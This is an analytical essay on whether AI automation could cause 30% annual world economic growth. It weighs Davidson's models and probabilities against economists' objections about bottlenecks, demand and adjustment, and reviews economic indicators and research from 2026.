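Output is A times capital, so doubling the machines doubles output, with no diminishing returns. If society reinvests a share s of output and a fraction δ of its capital wears out each year (δ had a different meaning in the research equation), capital grows at the rate sA − δ. Better technology raises A, and therefore the growth rate. William Nordhaus studied a model in which technology improves at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. Growth then accelerates without limit, but output remains finite at every date.

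If technology eventually stops improving, growth settles at a constant rate, which may or may not be explosive. For example, if society reinvests a quarter of its output and 5% of capital wears out each year, 30% growth requires every $1 of capital to produce $1.40 of output a year. Rich economies today produce much less than that. Full automation therefore allows very fast growth but does not guarantee 30% from the first day.

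In a more cautious model based on work by Robin Hanson, technology that makes capital more productive improves at a constant rate g. With a constant workforce, output grows at αg/(1−α), where α is capital's exponent. Raising α from 0.4 to 0.9 raises growth from 0.67g to 9g. If g is 1%, growth jumps to 9% a year and stays there. Hanson's own version assumes that the productivity of computers doubles every two years, and full automation then raises growth from 4.3% to 45%. Explosive growth can thus come from a single large jump in the growth rate, but only if the underlying technology improves quickly.

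These models treat all labor as equally easy to replace, but AI will automate some tasks sooner than others. Davidson therefore gives most weight to models that divide the economy into tasks, where the speed and breadth of automation matter most. His rough answer is that explosive growth would require AI to greatly speed up automation across a very wide range of tasks in production, research and the use of new technology. The tasks that people still do could limit growth.

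### Davidson's probabilities

In the main report, Davidson puts the probability that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time for explosive growth this century above 30%, and the probability of explosive growth if it does above one third. Multiplying the two gives his headline figure of more than 10%. These are lower bounds, and his best estimate of the probability of explosive growth this century, in an appendix, is about 30%.

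To reach it, he estimates the probability of a "virtual worker" by 2080. This is AI that can do anything a top human worker could do remotely, and he believes it would probably lead quickly to the necessary robots. The 2080 deadline leaves time for growth to build up before 2100. He combines three sources:

- Cotra's framework, based on when enough computing power will be affordable, gets 70% of the weight. Davidson reads it cautiously as implying a 50% chance.
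- A survey of AI experts gets 15% of the weight and implies 45%.
- His own earlier estimate, based on comparable historical developments, gets 15% of the weight and implies 15%.

The weighted average is about 45%. He then gives an 80% chance that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth, and a 75% chance that no unexpected bottleneck would prevent it. Multiplying these gives 60%, and multiplying that by the 45% gives 27%. Explosive growth from other causes adds about one percentage point.

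Davidson says that on another day his answer might be as low as 15% or as high as 60%. He reaches the 80% by starting from his 80% confidence in theories that trace growth to new ideas, raising it to 90% because some other theories agree, and subtracting ten points in case none of the models works once capital can replace human labor entirely. That deduction seems small, since nobody has observed such an economy, so the 80% deserves particular caution. He also acknowledges that he did very little research on the bottlenecks behind the 75%.

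### How far AI replaces researchers in late 2026

The AI forecasts in this calculation date from 2021 or earlier, and AI has since taken over some research work. Owen and Bye (2026) write in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a summary for the research group Epoch AI, that AI can already do software engineering for AI research, create data sets and optimize toward a defined measure of success. In a harder test, they asked whether recent models could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published and the models had never seen. The human technique trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempt achieved only 15% of the human technique's gain.

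That evidence covers only one technique, but a broader test gave a similar result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. AI can therefore do many of a researcher's tasks, but it is not yet the virtual worker Davidson describes, even leaving aside physical jobs.

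However, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at the evaluation group METR conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure. With more than 50 years left until 2080, Davidson's 45% chance of a virtual worker by then now looks low. Raising it to 80%, for example, while keeping his other figures would put the chance of explosive growth this century at nearly 50%. The result would then depend mostly on his 60% estimate of the chance that such AI would cause explosive growth.

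## Why economists doubt that AI would bring 30% growth

In his 60% estimate, Davidson allows only a one-in-four chance that an unexpected bottleneck would prevent explosive growth. Two of the economists who reviewed his report think the obstacles are much larger. Benjamin Jones considers 30% growth very unlikely, and Dietrich Vollrath puts its probability near zero even if AI can do every human task.

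### Bottlenecks

In 2018, a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine harvester. Benjamin Jones cites this as an example of progress that had little effect on GDP. Such advances made food so cheap that farming, once about half of the economy, is now a couple of percent of it. Similarly, the number of calculations a dollar buys has risen by more than 30% a year, yet US productivity growth seemed, if anything, to be slowing when Jones wrote in 2021. People spend a growing share of their money on things that improve slowly, such as window repair and treatment for broken limbs. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease.

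Ben Jones had worked out a formal version in 2017 with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones. In their model, production consists of many tasks, all of them essential. A task that nobody can automate or quickly improve becomes a bottleneck, and in the long run the economy grows only as fast as performance at that task improves. Davidson uses the example of a cheese sandwich. If machines make the bread and the cheese but a person has to assemble the sandwiches, output is limited by how fast that person can work.

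Davidson agrees that bottlenecks plausibly explain why a century of automation has not raised growth, but he thinks AI could be different. If it had every human ability, including the ability to learn new tasks, no human bottleneck would remain. Growth could also accelerate without complete automation if AI automated a rising share of the remaining tasks each year, say half in the first year, two-thirds of the rest in the second, and three-quarters of what was left in the third. People may always want human carers, athletes and priests, but a single group that didn't mind machines could grow explosively on its own. Davidson also notes that none of the huge number of essential tasks has yet permanently limited productivity. This last point is weak because it shows only that people have improved the essential tasks fast enough for growth of about 2%.

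Jones has another objection, which applies even if AI can do every task. A self-driving car replaces the driver, but adding more self-driving cars doesn't get anyone across town faster and may make traffic worse. Faster travel requires somebody to invent a new way of traveling. This is a good objection to models in which AI only produces goods, but Davidson's argument relies on AI that also does research.

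### If AI did half of all tasks

Jones and Davidson also tried to work out how tight a bottleneck would be. Suppose AI does half of the tasks in the economy and becomes infinitely productive at them. Jones put the resulting rise in income per person at only 50%. Davidson calculated that output would quadruple. His result follows from a standard formula:

Y = (½x^ρ + ½z^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here x is output from the half that AI does, z is output from the other half, and ρ measures how well more of one makes up for less of the other. The elasticity of substitution between the two halves is σ = 1/(1−ρ). Davidson sets ρ at −½, so σ is two-thirds. If x and z both start at 1, so does Y. As x grows without limit, x^(−½) shrinks to zero and only the second term remains:

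Y = (½)^(−2) = 4

Getting close to this limit takes enormous progress. A tenfold increase in x multiplies output by 2.3, and a hundredfold increase by 3.3.

For any negative ρ, the largest possible gain is a factor of 2^(−1/ρ). A gain of 50% requires ρ to be about −1.71, which makes σ about 0.37. Benjamin Jones did not state the value he used, but if he used this formula, his whole disagreement with Davidson is about σ. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites Young's estimate of around 0.4 to 0.5 for substitution between capital and labor. If that range also applies between tasks, the gain is between 59% and 100%, which is closer to Benjamin Jones's figure than to Davidson's.

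However, the formula with z fixed leaves out the fact that when AI takes over half of the tasks, the people who used to do them can move to the other half. If they all moved and were equally good at the work, z would double, and so would the final gain, to threefold with Jones's implied σ and eightfold with Davidson's.

These gains happen only once. When AI is so productive that its term in the formula has nearly vanished, improving it further adds almost nothing, and output grows only as fast as z. A fourfold gain spread over 50 years would add less than 3 percentage points a year to growth. At 30% annual growth, output quadruples in a little over five years, so AI would have to automate half of all tasks, and become vastly more productive at them, within that time.

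Davidson estimates the probability of more than ten years of 30% growth, and ten such years would multiply output almost 14-fold. The table shows what share of tasks AI would have to take over in that decade if it became infinitely productive at them and productivity at the other tasks did not improve.

| σ | Largest gain from automating half of tasks | Years of 30% growth this provides | Share of tasks needed for ten years of 30% growth | Share needed if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks |
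|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 1.5-fold | 1.5 | 99% | 81% |
| 0.50 | 2-fold | 2.6 | 93% | 73% |
| 0.67 | 4-fold | 5.3 | 73% | 58% |

Even the lowest of these figures means automating more than half of the economy in ten years, probably including much physical work.

### Would people want that much more?

Vollrath's doubts are about demand. If productivity grew by 30% a year and only a third of that growth reached wages, someone who started work at 21 would have four times their starting living standard by 35, and might retire or work 15 hours a week. People would then take much of their gains as leisure, which GWP does not count.

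Spending would also shift. When refrigerators get cheaper, people who already own one take a vacation or a class rather than buy ten more. If productivity doubles every year for one product and never improves for another, spending moves toward the second, and overall productivity growth falls toward zero. Vollrath adds that people value some things, such as a suit of hand-spun yarn, partly because they take a long time to make, and that he would not want a faster dinner out with his wife. Assuming AI can replace people in every task, he gives about a 20% chance of explosive growth in productivity and about a 0% chance of explosive growth in output.

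Davidson replied that average income worldwide is only about a sixth of the American average. If AI raised everyone to the American average, GWP would rise sixfold, which is almost seven years of growth at 30%, without requiring demand for more than Americans already have. He also named two kinds of spending that might never reach a limit. People would pay a great deal for research into longer and healthier lives, and countries competing for power might spend more on weapons as weapons improved.

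Vollrath conceded much of this. He called global poverty a good counterargument, agreed about military spending, and said he would always want more health but not always more butlers. He still expected productivity to level off, but conceded that this might not happen until it reached 100 or 1,000 times today's level. Productivity could grow at 30% a year for almost 18 years before it had risen a hundredfold, so his estimate of about 0% is hard to reconcile with his concessions.

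The argument about leisure also weakens if AI replaces workers, because people can then stop working without reducing output. Vollrath accepted that such an economy would probably come eventually, but asked how many robot servants one family could use.

Another reviewer, Paul Gaggl, estimated how long it would take to reach a limit on consumption. He set the limit at roughly $4 billion per person a year, because Bill Gates's wealth had grown by about that much in a year. Starting from a world average of about $23,000, growth of 30% a year would bring everyone to that level in about 46 years, while growth of 2% would take more than 600. An increase in wealth is a poor measure of what anyone can consume, but even a limit a thousand times lower would take about 20 years to reach at 30% growth. Limited demand is therefore a weaker argument against a decade of 30% growth than against a century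 of it, and Gaggl found a few decades of explosive growth conceivable.

### New equipment and old interests

Benjamin Jones doubts that an economy could replace its equipment, buildings and skills fast enough to grow by 30% a year. Moving from the horse to the airplane required airports, new supply chains and new professions, and put most stables and coach drivers out of business. Owners and workers who face such losses try to prevent them, and governments already struggle to help displaced workers at ordinary growth rates. Most of the world's people live in countries that have not managed to adopt even existing technology. Research can also be slow. An AI that needed a larger particle collider to test its theories would have to wait years for the results.

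Davidson replied that AI could do a great deal without new infrastructure, such as giving medical and legal advice, teaching, or guiding a plumber through a job. Where the law requires a licensed professional, AI could do most of the work and the professional could approve it. Jones answered that if the professional's part is really necessary, it becomes the next bottleneck. He also expected doctors, lawyers and public-sector unions to resist.

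Davidson argues that political resistance would have to succeed everywhere, because a single region that allowed full automation could grow until it dominated GWP. A region that starts with 1% of world output and grows by 30% a year, while the rest grows by 3%, would need about 20 years to produce half of the total. Davidson also points out that individual businesses already grow by 30% a year. But the world as a whole can't grow the way a business does, by hiring people and buying equipment from the rest of the economy.

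Jones is most doubtful that 30% growth could last for a long time. A century of it would multiply income about 250 billion times, which he considers practically infinite.

### Signs in the data

If explosive growth were close, economic statistics should show early signs of it. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to capital, and concluded that a singularity was not near. Davidson counts seven tests on US data. Five were negative, and the other two showed trends so slow that extrapolating them gives explosive growth only around 2100. Because the data ended in 2014, Davidson takes the results as a reason to doubt explosive growth before 2040, but not in the second half of the century.

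The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates this work with 12 indicators. As of July 1, 2026, the lab saw "no decisive evidence" of a transformation:

| Lab's rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; computing equipment's share of business equipment; software's share of software and research assets; electricity generation |
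| Neutral | Growth of output, labor productivity and total factor productivity; two measures of capital's share along supply chains; energy consumption |

Capital's share matters because, in one of Davidson's models, growth accelerates once the share passes 75%. But the lab compares recent figures with the level of the trend in 2010, so an indicator that has risen steadily for decades can earn a "strong" rating even if its pace hasn't changed recently. The lab says capital's share is continuing its historical upward trend, which is consistent with a slow approach to explosive growth but is not evidence that AI has sped anything up.

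Productivity figures are also ambiguous. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab, estimated that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, up from an average of 1.4% over the past decade (Fortune, 2026). But the lab's July update found no break from recent levels in labor productivity growth. One good year is weak evidence of a new trend, and 2.7% is far below 30%.

Investment has changed much more. Wachter and Wachter report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 are about double that. They calculate that spending on this scale makes sense if a boom multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. That figure reflects what investors expect, and only for one sector. The sector might become far more productive without greatly speeding up growth in the whole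 economy, as farming did with the combine harvester.

### How the debate has moved since 2021

In 2021, Benjamin Jones saw no sign that machine learning was close to taking over general cognitive work, and thought this would require a different kind of AI. That argument is now dated, because systems built with machine learning do some of this work. His arguments about bottlenecks and adjustment don't depend on it, and economists have since developed the bottleneck argument much further.

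Forecasts still differ enormously. Davidson's report and *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, both treat explosive growth as a serious possibility. Daron Acemoglu, by contrast, expects AI to raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from given inputs) by no more than 0.66% over ten years, according to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). He thinks AI will struggle with tasks that depend heavily on context and have no clear measure of success.

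*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes an attempt by Epoch AI to bridge this gap with a model called GATE. Growth surges in the model more easily than Potlogea and Ho had expected. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), includes bottlenecks but uses a single fixed number for how well AI and human labor substitute for each other. The model also leaves out laws that might keep people in jobs such as judge or lawyer, and leaving them out favors fast growth.

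Pascual Restrepo asks what happens after AI has automated every bottleneck task, though it is disputed whether that will ever happen. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds physical tasks to his model and shows that human labor remains necessary if even one essential physical task cannot be automated, however much computing power is available.

The most detailed case for slow growth comes from Charles Jones and Tonetti, who call bottleneck tasks "weak links". They first measured past automation in the United States, partly by asking ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic". They found that machines improve at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people do at the same task, so an economy gains mainly by moving tasks from people to machines. If American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, 87% of their productivity growth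 up to 2023 would not have happened.

Jones and Tonetti's model projects automation forward, with AI helping to produce both goods and ideas. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060. Jones and Tonetti describe even this explosion as notably slow, because it can't happen until machines can do the last tasks. But growth must pass 30% before income becomes infinite, so their extreme case meets Davidson's definition of explosive growth about 40 years before his deadline. Their work is good evidence against an explosion in the next few years, but much weaker evidence against one this century.

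Much of the remaining disagreement is about how fast automation will happen. The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. Its author expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than they assume. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, replies in effect that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of tasks. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

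*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI research. If AI can do a share α of research tasks and computing power is unlimited, the most research that L human researchers can support is

R = L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

With α at one half and σ at two-thirds, this gives the same eightfold gain as before. With α at 90%, the gain is a thousandfold, or a hundredfold if σ is 0.5. So research can increase hugely before a bottleneck stops further progress. For growth to keep accelerating, AI has to become cheaper to run and keep taking over tasks that only people could do. If it takes them over too slowly, people become the limiting factor and growth slows.

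Davidson has returned to the question in a paper with Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists it as *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, and *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes what appears to be the same model. In that model, advances in one field of technology help research in others, and growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.
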